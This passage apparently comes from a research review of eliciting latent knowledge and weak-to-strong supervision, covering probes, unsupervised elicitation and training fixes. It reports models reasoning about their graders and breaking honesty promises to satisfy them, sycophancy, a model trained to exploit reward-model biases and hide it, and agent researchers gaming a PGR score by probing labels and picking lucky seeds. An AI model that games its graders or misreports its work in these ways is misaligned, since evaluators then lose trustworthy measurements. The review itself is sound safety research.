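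The preference-trained hints show that people can like hints without learning much from them. Shu and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on 18,891 choices between sets of hints. People preferred the resulting hints to the original ones 62.2% of the time, but were only slightly better than chance at spotting AI text when using them. The original raters had also favoured longer explanations when the lengths differed by more than 50 words.

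Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one needs the correct answer as an input, which is what makes it useful. If a developer entered a different answer, the same procedure would presumably use the simulator of human judgment to train hints that lead people to that answer.

### Whether the model simulates the judge too

In all of these setups, the developers built the judge simulator, and the model they trained against it didn't need its own. The model might just have learned a habit, such as agreeing, sounding confident or writing at length, because answers like that tended to score well.

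There is now good evidence that some models go further and reason, unprompted, about their grader, the automated process that scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases of this in models from several developers. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their output to suit. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of cases and chose the action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

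Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why a model acts as it does, since the model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or mention a belief that has no effect. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief and observed the model's behaviour. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and another on documents describing one that rewards honesty. In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The two copies should behave differently if the model tries to satisfy its grader, and alike if it follows a fixed habit.

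The test was a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the later version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. In coding tests about style, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, while its responses to differences between users and developers changed little. Another model, trained to cheat on tests, became more sensitive to what it believed graders wanted, and the average shift in its behaviour rose from 33 to 86 points.

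These were intermediate versions of o3, trained for capabilities without safety training, so the numbers don't describe the released model. They do show that training on scores can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about the judge. Developers can also train such a model deliberately. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of a model trained to exploit reward models' systematic biases and to hide that it does so.

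The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed. In Yao and colleagues' tests, several models switched to an answer the user proposed almost as often when they had been sure of their own answer as when they had been unsure. This rules out the explanation that they were weighing the user's opinion as evidence. The switching looks like a habit, although a model that had learned that people like it when it gives in would do the same.

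Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement varied with the user profile a model was given. A one-paragraph profile raised it by 7 points on average when it described the person the message was written for, and made little difference when it described somebody else. The models may have been inferring what that person wanted to hear. But a matching profile could also have made the person's claim seem more believable, and the user isn't necessarily the judge whose scores were used to train the models.

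The two explanations also overlap, because a crude enough simulator of the judge is hardly different from a habit of pleasing. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), for example, treats sycophancy as the sensible choice for a model that represents its judge too simply, with a single number for how much agreement matters.

A judge with unusual tastes or a new blind spot would reveal the difference between a model with a habit of pleasing and one that simulates its judge. Suppose a model learns from documents that its next judge marks down flattery and has a mistaken belief about dividing negative numbers. A model with a habit of pleasing would keep flattering, and would still answer −4 as long as nobody in the conversation suggested −3. A model that simulates its judge would drop the flattery and answer −3, a mistake that its training might never have rewarded. The second model is the dangerous one for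 the vault because it could exploit whatever the people watching the cameras miss.

### When scores can be checked against facts

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds. If a score depends only on whether the answer is true, fooling people doesn't raise it. In the Python example, scoring the correct answer (−4) as 1 and the wrong one (−3) as 0 would cut the chance of the wrong answer from 30% to 14% at β = 1, and to 2% at β = 3. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a score still favours wrong answers, the check is badly specified, whereas a reward model that favours them may be accurately reproducing human preferences.

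As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for correct answers and the programming model only for passing every test. Accuracy went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had before.

However, the check has to cover everything that matters. The programs that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators also came from a model whose score depended on real tests, but only on the two easiest. Checking the verdict also leaves the explanation unchecked. When Shu and colleagues rewarded a model for its own correct verdicts, it recognised AI text 85.6% of the time, but people who read its hints were right only 54.7% of the time.

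Scoring answers against the facts also doesn't guarantee that the model learns to predict what is true rather than what the checker believes. As with the two reporters in the vault, the difference may show only on questions that nobody can check.

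## Whether models keep the judge's beliefs and the facts apart

A model can report facts that its judge gets wrong only if it represents those facts separately from the judge's beliefs. Researchers have tested whether models can predict people who know less than the models do, and have looked for both kinds of information in the models' internal activity.

### Predicting someone who knows less

In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3.5-397B stand in for real school students. When they told it to play a student, its results bore little relation to that student's. On the science part of a Brazilian national exam, real students got 39% of the questions right, while the model playing them got about 82%. In recorded maths tutoring sessions, the role-playing model made no error on 82% to 93% of the turns where the real student had made one.

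The researchers call this *competence leakage*, because knowledge that the student is supposed to lack gets into the answers. The term describes only some of the results, since the model also misjudged how many mistakes to make. On Chinese third-grade maths, the role-played pupils scored about 50% and the real ones 83%.

They then asked the same model, without extra training, to predict the student in the third person. The model used the student's earlier answers to describe the student and predict which mistake, if any, the student would make next. Fixed rules turned that prediction into limits on the answer. In one question, a student walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and returns at 15 metres a minute. The average speed is 12, but the model predicted that this student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real student got the question wrong, while every version that role-played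 the student answered 12.

| | Real students | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian exam, answers right | 39% | About 82% | 38% |
| Chinese maths, answers right | 83% | About 50% | 83% |
| Students' errors reproduced, sessions with human tutors | – | At most 17% | 32% |
| Students' errors reproduced, sessions with an AI tutor | – | At most 11% | 57% |

An error counted as reproduced only if it had the same type, place and cause as the student's. But the averages make the method look better than it is. On the Chinese questions, it correctly predicted whether a student would succeed 75% of the time, while a program that always predicted success would have been right 83% of the time. In the sessions with an AI tutor, only about a quarter of the errors the method produced matched the student's.

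Still, the comparison suggests that knowing more than the judge helps a model simulate the judge. A model can better predict that a student will wrongly average two speeds if it knows the right method and the step where this student will abandon it. Telling a chatbot to play someone ignorant is a poor test of that ability, because developers train chatbots to be correct.

### One place for the answer, another for whose answer it is

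If a text says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, a capable language model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the parts of the model that keep these two answers separate.

The first test was whether models could infer a character's belief from what the character had seen. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, in some cases because they tended to answer with the colour mentioned last. Three models with about 7 billion parameters succeeded regardless of the order in which the colours were mentioned. Today's leading models are far larger, so they very probably have this ability too.

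The researchers then copied small parts of a model's internal activity from one sentence to another just before the model answered. Copying one part changed the colour in the answer, almost as strongly for questions about reality as for questions about Anna's belief. This part therefore holds a colour without marking whether it is the real one or the one Anna believes. Copying a different part switched the answer between what Anna believed and what was true, without bringing in a colour from the other sentence.

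A tool that read only the first part would find "blue" but couldn't show whether that was a fact or Anna's mistake. It would also need to read the second part, which selects between the two.

These sentences are very simple, and the text gives both colours, whereas in the vault no text states where the diamond is or what the guards believe. The experiment shows that a model can keep a belief and a fact apart, but it doesn't show which of the two the model would report after training on a judge's labels.

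### Linear probes

As a language model reads, each layer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Researchers usually choose w and b using statements they know to be true or false, and leave the model unchanged. If the probe works on new statements, the activations contain information about truth in an easily readable form. That doesn't prove the model uses this information when it answers.

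The OpenAI team that trained large models on small models' labels also used probes. On a subset of their language tasks, a probe fitted to the pretrained model with correct labels was right 72% of the time, and fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When the team fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels before fitting a probe with correct labels, the probe reached 78%, which closed 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than that model's own answers.

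So training on the weak labels, despite their errors, made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activity. This is probably because most of the labels were right, so training strengthened features relevant to the task. The team compared this to earlier work on spurious cues, where training on biased labels produced biased answers but a linear probe could still easily find the intended concept.

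The result is less reassuring for the vault, because the probe needed correct labels and the averages don't separate the questions the supervisor got wrong from the rest. The supervisor was also a small network, and its mistakes may be harder for a large model to learn than a person's mistakes would be.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models for which it was useful to represent both the truth and a mistaken opinion. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The labels were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a mistaken rule when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

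The researchers fitted probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tried them on Bob's hardest. Bob's own answers scored 0.53, which served as the baseline, and a probe given every advantage scored 0.87. The best method scored about 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. The models therefore still contained much of the truth, in a form that probes could read, while giving Bob's wrong answers.

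The results depended heavily on the layer. Early layers contained little useful information. In the middle layers, probes usually followed the truth whichever name was in the prompt, but in later layers they sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. The probes were trained on Alice's questions, where the truth and the model's answer are the same, so training didn't favour one over the other. To address this, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best one on familiar questions.

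Probes could also read Bob's opinions. Those trained on his answers didn't switch to the model's correct output on Alice's questions, which suggests that the model still represented what Bob would have said. A probe can therefore find either person's opinion, depending on the labels used to train it.

The researchers also built a detector that flags unusual activity inside the model without determining the correct answer. They trained it only on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could warn developers that a model's answer is unreliable even if they can't work out the right one.

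But these models had to retain knowledge of the truth to answer Alice's questions, and training only on a judge's labels doesn't create that need. The OpenAI models weren't trained on anything like Alice's questions either, yet the truth became easier to read in them, so the knowledge can probably survive at least a short period of training on the judge's labels alone.

Newer probes are good at ranking true ordinary statements above false ones, but less good at confirming that a given statement is true. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a truth direction with a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models. But when the threshold let through only 1% of false statements, the probe identified only half of the true ones. Anyone using it to confirm that plans were safe would have to reject many safe plans or accept more unsafe ones.

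Models in ordinary use may also have less hidden knowledge than the quirky models suggest. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), which avoids training a classifier, answers "Mostly Not" in its title. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Mallen and colleagues deliberately created a gap between what their models represented and what those models answered.

### Looking for truth without labels

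When a model knows more than any available judge, nobody can supply correct labels for a probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using logic instead. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), writes each question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of each group, so the probe can't simply detect the last word, and then looks for a probe with the lowest average value of

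loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two versions are true. The first term is lowest when they add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5. Nothing in the loss determines which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy.

Across five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions meant to mislead the models. This did not mislead most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS applied to UnifiedQA was 82.1% accurate without the misleading questions and 83.8% accurate with them.

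### Whose opinion the search finds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nothing in this loss is specific to truth. Any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether Alice would answer "yes", can make the loss zero. If p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, the two always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. So if a judge has a firm opinion on every question, those opinions give zero loss, just as the facts do.

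The proof shows that such a probe could exist, but it doesn't show that a linear probe can express it or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tried to produce the failure with film reviews. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes sorted the prompts by the added word.

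Farquhar and colleagues next replaced the random words with "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. The methods found Alice's opinion and mostly missed the review's. They acknowledge that this doesn't quite prove the methods had found a belief, because a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

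Another test avoided that shortcut. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice classified texts correctly except for those about companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion of the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given, while the other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct one.

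One reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that few features in a model behave like truth, so people could list them all and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the list would be short, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

Results from the quirky models partly support CCS. When Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS probes on Alice's easy questions, the probes rarely switched to following the model's output on Bob's. But they recovered only 54% of the gap, and only 15% when fitted on all the questions, as they would be if no labels were available. EleutherAI also found that CCS results varied a lot between runs, datasets and models, and proposed a successor, VINC-S, that reintroduces some supervision.

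### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a stronger idea of consistency. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), searches for a complete set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given the rest) − (number of contradictions).

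The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly labels or relabels an example and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, especially early on, some that lower it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
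| Questions about common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The second row is the most encouraging evidence that a model can separate truth from opinion, because the questions cover common misconceptions and the model's most coherent labels mostly matched the facts. But people have also written corrections of these misconceptions, which the model may have learned to favour, and no such corrections would exist for a theft that fools everyone.

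ICM also worked on a task that people do poorly, telling which of two blog posts a man had written. It was about 80% accurate, compared with 60% for human annotators. In a larger test, the researchers used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored as well on average as one trained with human labels, but another reward model did the scoring, and its biases could have affected the result.

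ICM finds the concept a model already associates with a question. It failed when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because the model didn't already associate that rule with poem quality. For "Is the diamond safe?", the result therefore depends on whether the model associates the question with the diamond's safety or with what people would conclude.

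*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such methods in terms of description length. The most coherent labels are those the pretrained model can encode most briefly. As in the earlier count of bits, this favours the truth only if the truth is shorter to describe than the judge's opinion. A model trained on human writing may have short descriptions of both.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added features to the data that a method could pick up instead of the truth. They tested CCS and a relative of ICM that needs less compute, along with several other methods, including probes fitted on easy questions. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered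 accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

In another test, the prompt asked whether statements about politics were factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining several probes, or adding a few easy labelled questions, helped in some tests but not reliably. The researchers could detect these failures because they knew the right answers. Someone using the methods on questions beyond human ability might not notice such failures until something went badly wrong.

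### Playing someone who is wrong

A model that writes as Charles Darwin may state that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes to test whether such role-play changes what a model represents as true. They studied 15 historical characters, mainly with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, and scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

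| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by a false claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training in a character's views and self-description | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row uses different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't exactly comparable to the others. Light role-play training changed what the model stated but hardly changed the probe's readings, while the other kinds of training changed both. Heavy training on a judge's labels might also change both. If the model came to believe the judge's mistakes, it would have no separate representation of the truth for a probe to detect.

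The probe may not measure only truth either. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after light training, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it. Claims that people once believed were therefore already more than a third of the way from false to true. The subject matter may explain some of this, but Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probes could be tracking how likely a statement is to appear in text, which would give popular mistakes a high score.

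### Readers more flexible than a probe

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) applied more open-ended tools to a model trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The *logit lens* converts activity midway through the network into guesses at the next word, and *sparse autoencoders* split activity into many features that people can try to interpret. Both helped recover the word. The researchers could tell that the tools had worked because they had chosen the word themselves.

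*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two systems, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, that train a decoder to interpret a model's activations. Its own method trains a second personality inside the model to report information the model has. All three resemble the reporter in the vault example, and they can fail in the same way if they learn from people's answers.

### Telling "true" from "the judge thinks so"

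A small calculation shows why ordinary labels aren't enough. Suppose a model represents the truth of a statement along one direction with strength s, and the judge's opinion along another, at right angles to the first, with strength j. Let t be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let o be +1 or −1 according to whether the judge believes it. On every labelled example, the judge is right, so t = o. A probe fitted with the usual penalty on large weights will weight each direction in proportion to its strength, so that

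probe's score ∝ s² × t + j² × o.

For the claim that the stolen diamond is safe, t = −1 and o = +1, so the score is proportional to j² − s². The probe therefore classifies the claim as true whenever the model represents the judge's opinion more strongly than the truth. If the opinion is represented twice as strongly, it counts four times as much as the truth in the score. Adding more labels of the same kind doesn't change this, because the judge's opinion and the truth always agree in them.

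Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to training that depends only on a model's behaviour, so looking inside the model is a reasonable response. But choosing a probe by how well it matches the judge's labels again relies only on answers, in this case the probe's.

To separate truth from opinion, developers need statements on which they differ:

| Statement | Truth probe | Probe for the judge's opinion |
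|---|---|---|
| True, and the judge believes it | High | High |
| True, but the judge rejects it | High | Low |
| False, but the judge believes it | Low | High |
| False, and the judge rejects it | Low | Low |

Sturgeon and colleagues' statements cover all four rows for people in the past, whose mistakes we can now recognise. For present-day judges, nobody can fill in the middle rows with mistakes that everyone still makes, because nobody recognises them yet. Developers could use a less informed judge, such as a guard who sees only one camera, and label the examples using all the other cameras. But a probe that passed this test might have learned what a person with every camera would believe, and it would then fail if the thief hacked them all.

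A more direct test would change the facts and the judge's evidence separately, much as Steele and colleagues varied the colour of a cup and what a character had seen. In a simulated vault, developers could remove the diamond while leaving the footage unchanged, then leave the diamond in place and fake footage of a theft. A truth probe's reading should change in the first case and stay the same in the second. Passing would be good evidence that the probe tracks the facts for the kinds of theft in the simulation, but developers can only simulate thefts that they can think of or that their tools can generate.

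## Training changes that favour the facts over the judge

A probe reads information out of a finished model, but developers would rather train the model to give its best answer. Researchers have tried changing how much weight the loss gives to the student model's own predictions, which assumptions about the judge are built into the loss, what information the student gets about who is judging, and which labels the student is trained on.

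### Rewarding the student for its own answers

Plain fine-tuning treats every difference between student and supervisor as the student's mistake. Burns and colleagues added a term that lets the student keep some of its own answers. With this *confidence loss*,

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂).

CE is cross-entropy, f is the student's probability of "yes", w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rose steadily over the first fifth of training, from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

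This is the same as training on one blended label, (1 − α)w + αf̂, where w is the supervisor's label and f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.4. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.9. With the blended label, the student's answer rounds to 0, so if α is 0.75 the label is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and the student moves away from the mistake. If the student had started at 0.6, the blended label would have been 0.975, and training would have pushed it further into the mistake.

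Once α passes 0.5, the blended label always falls on the same side as the student's rounded answer, whatever the supervisor's label is. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. After that, the student can change its answer to a question only because of what it learns from other questions. The loss therefore reinforces the student's errors, including any it has already copied from the supervisor, as readily as its correct answers.

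A student could also satisfy the second term by confidently answering "yes" to everything. To prevent this, the researchers moved the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch counted as "yes". This works for a balanced test set, but someone screening plans for theft doesn't know what share of them involve theft.

The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, which had less knowledge of their own to preserve.

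But the loss barely helped in the earlier experiment that put the supervisor's answer in the prompt, where average PGR was still only 0.046. The students had probably learned to repeat the visible answer while α was still small, and the loss then made them more confident in that answer.

The confidence loss can also reduce accuracy when the supervisor is poor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-2 labelled yes-or-no reading questions for a 14-billion-parameter student and got 64.9% of them right. The student reached 65.9% with plain fine-tuning but only 62.2% with the confidence loss. With a supervisor that was right 78.9% of the time, the confidence loss raised the student's accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%.

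Theory gives some support for rewarding confidence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) finds that students generalise better from weak labels when their predictions are more decisive. But *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) says the main danger is a strong model that is confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots. It suggests monitoring the variance of the strong model's predictions for early warning.

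### Smaller steps and better preparation

On chess, students recovered less of the performance gap when they were much larger than their supervisor. Burns and colleagues therefore tried *bootstrapping*, which splits a large size difference into several small steps. The supervisor labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which labelled new puzzles for a larger one, which labelled puzzles for the final student. With plain training, accuracy levelled off as the size difference grew, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. Bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where a larger size difference hadn't reduced the share of the performance gap recovered with plain training.

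*Trust Functions* repeated the idea on chess with newer models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The largest model solved 38.1% of puzzles when it learned directly from the smallest and 39.1% when it learned through a chain of intermediate models. Filtering out doubtful labels helped much more than adding steps. The chain scored 48.2% with a filter at every step, compared with 44.1% when the largest model learned only from the smallest model's filtered labels.

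Bootstrapping offers little protection against simple, systematic mistakes. If the first student in the chain can learn the engineer's misconception about dividing negative numbers, the larger students probably can too.

*Generative fine-tuning* trains the student on task-related text before it sees any weak labels. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing which replies people had preferred. They wanted to make task-relevant features more prominent inside the model. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a strong ceiling given the same fine-tuning. Combined with early stopping based on correct labels, it brought PGR to 30–40%.

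Some of the replies came from people or from stronger models, so the text may have leaked what a good reply looks like. Training on more text by and about people could also make their opinions more prominent, along with the facts.

Several standard ways of limiting what a network learns from its labels made no significant difference:

- stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
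- low-rank updates (LoRA)
- a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels.

Adding random errors to the labels made students worse at imitating the supervisor early in training, but no more accurate in the end. These were preliminary tests without much tuning. Burns and colleagues note that their students were already bad at imitating small networks, so limits on imitation might matter more for a student that imitates its judge well. But none of these limits separates facts from the judge's habits, so a tighter one can keep the student from learning either.

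### Modelling how the judge errs

If developers knew when a judge was likely to be wrong, they could correct for it. A *noisy-channel* model treats each label as the true answer after it has passed through an unreliable channel, and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(true answer | label) ∝ P(label | true answer) × P(true answer before seeing the label).

Suppose a strong model thinks there is an 80% chance that a snippet of code works, and the engineer marks it as broken.

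| How often the engineer is wrong about such snippets | Chance that the code works, given the label |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 97% |

On ordinary code, the engineer's label takes precedence over the model's prediction. If the engineer is wrong half the time, the label carries no information. On snippets that trigger the misconception about division, a label of "broken" is evidence that the code works.

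The supervisor's error rates are hard to estimate without correct answers. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents found a way to estimate them for pairs of chatbot replies. The method first asks the strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders. It then lets the supervisor's error rates depend on four things: the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average answer, how stable that answer is, and whether the two models agree. It chooses the rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable, then uses Bayes' rule to turn each label into a probability for the true answer. The student trains on those probabilities, and its predictions are used to help re-estimate the error rates. The cycle then runs once more.

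The supervisor's labels can't settle the error rates by themselves. If "yes" is true with probability π and the supervisor errs at rate e, it will answer "yes" with probability

π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e.

This is 0.74 if π is 0.8 and e is 0.1, and also if π is 0.2 and e is 0.9. A supervisor that is usually right and one that is usually wrong can therefore produce the same labels. The method uses the strong model's own answers to choose between these two cases, so it can correct only mistakes that the strong model doesn't also make. If the model's first answer about the vault is what a person watching the footage would say, the method will rate that person as reliable.

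*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes a related approach in theory, by modelling what people believed when they gave feedback. In one example, a robot hand stops in front of a ball, and a person who thinks it has grasped the ball gives it a good mark. A developer who knows this can infer that the person wants the ball grasped. Otherwise, the developer would conclude that the person wants the hand in front of the ball. Even a correct model of the person's beliefs can leave some ambiguity about what the person wants.

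### Nine automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents. Each had its own workspace and started with a different vague direction. The agents shared a forum and code storage, and could submit methods to a server that returned each method's PGR. The student had 4 billion parameters and the supervisor 0.5 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better.

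Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best of them reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The noisy-channel method was one of several that did well:

| Method | PGR |
|---|---|
| Best method from the agents | 0.97 |
| Favour labels that agree with a contrast-consistent search probe, then train for verdicts that don't depend on the order of the replies | 0.93 |
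| Noisy channel | 0.78 |
| Keep the half of the labels that best fit how the strong model groups the examples | 0.75 |
| Start with the supervisor's most confident labels, then add the rest | 0.68 |
| Soften the labels that the student finds hardest to learn | 0.62 |
| Best method tuned by people | 0.23 |

The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in PGR to work out the correct label.

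Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were also using the test set to choose between legitimate methods, which probably inflated the 0.97 somewhat.

Results on new tasks were mixed. The best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human-tuned result on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code, where the student's first guesses were much weaker.

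Wen and colleagues then tried the noisy-channel method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and didn't let the model reason.

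These methods train a student without correct answers, but the agents needed correct answers to find out which methods worked. If human approval had replaced the server's score, the agents would have had a reason to find methods that merely looked good. This would have been the judge problem again, applied to research results instead of labels. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that optimisation concentrates an automated researcher's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

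### Telling the student who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, describes the judge in every training prompt so that the student can learn how answers depend on who is judging. After training, developers tell the student that it has a better judge. Other remedies instead try to stop the student from predicting a flawed judge.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The prompt described how suggestible the judge was, as a number s, and the reward was:

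| The user's answer | Reward for saying "correct" | Reward for saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

When the user is wrong, the model earns more reward for correcting them if s, which measures how easily the judge is swayed, is below 1, and more for agreeing if s is above 1. Training used values of s from 0.5 to 1.5. If these values were evenly spread, a model that couldn't see s would earn the same reward on average for agreeing with a wrong answer as for correcting it. The researchers then tested the model by giving it a description of a judge who couldn't be swayed at all (s = 0), which it had never seen in training.

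The model trained with descriptions wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them. Training with randomly mismatched descriptions gave 47.6%, so the extra text alone didn't help. The 21.6% is an average of nine runs, three of which didn't overcome the model's original tendency to agree. If those three stayed near the original rate of 47%, the other six must have averaged about 9%.

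In a second experiment, a model learned to write about politics from articles in four styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When the researchers asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when it was trained without the descriptions. It had scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions prevented just under half of the drop. A Claude model scored the writing, and a closely related model had written the training articles, which may have affected the result.

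Both tests are easier than the vault. In the arithmetic task, judges with s below 1 already rewarded the truth, so following the final description meant doing more of what training had encouraged. In the political task, the biases pointed in opposite directions, and an unbiased article lay somewhere between the examples. When the same footage fools every available judge, as in the vault, the student has to work out what a better judge would say without having seen one.

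The method also relies on the student accurately simulating a judge who knows everything the student knows. The student might instead simulate an unusually careful person watching the same footage. The ELK prize proposal to train on increasingly careful judges faced the same objection.

### Choosing which labels to trust

One simple way to remove bad labels is to keep only those the judge is most confident about. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the top 5% to 20%, which helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. This filtering also can't remove mistakes that the judge is sure of.

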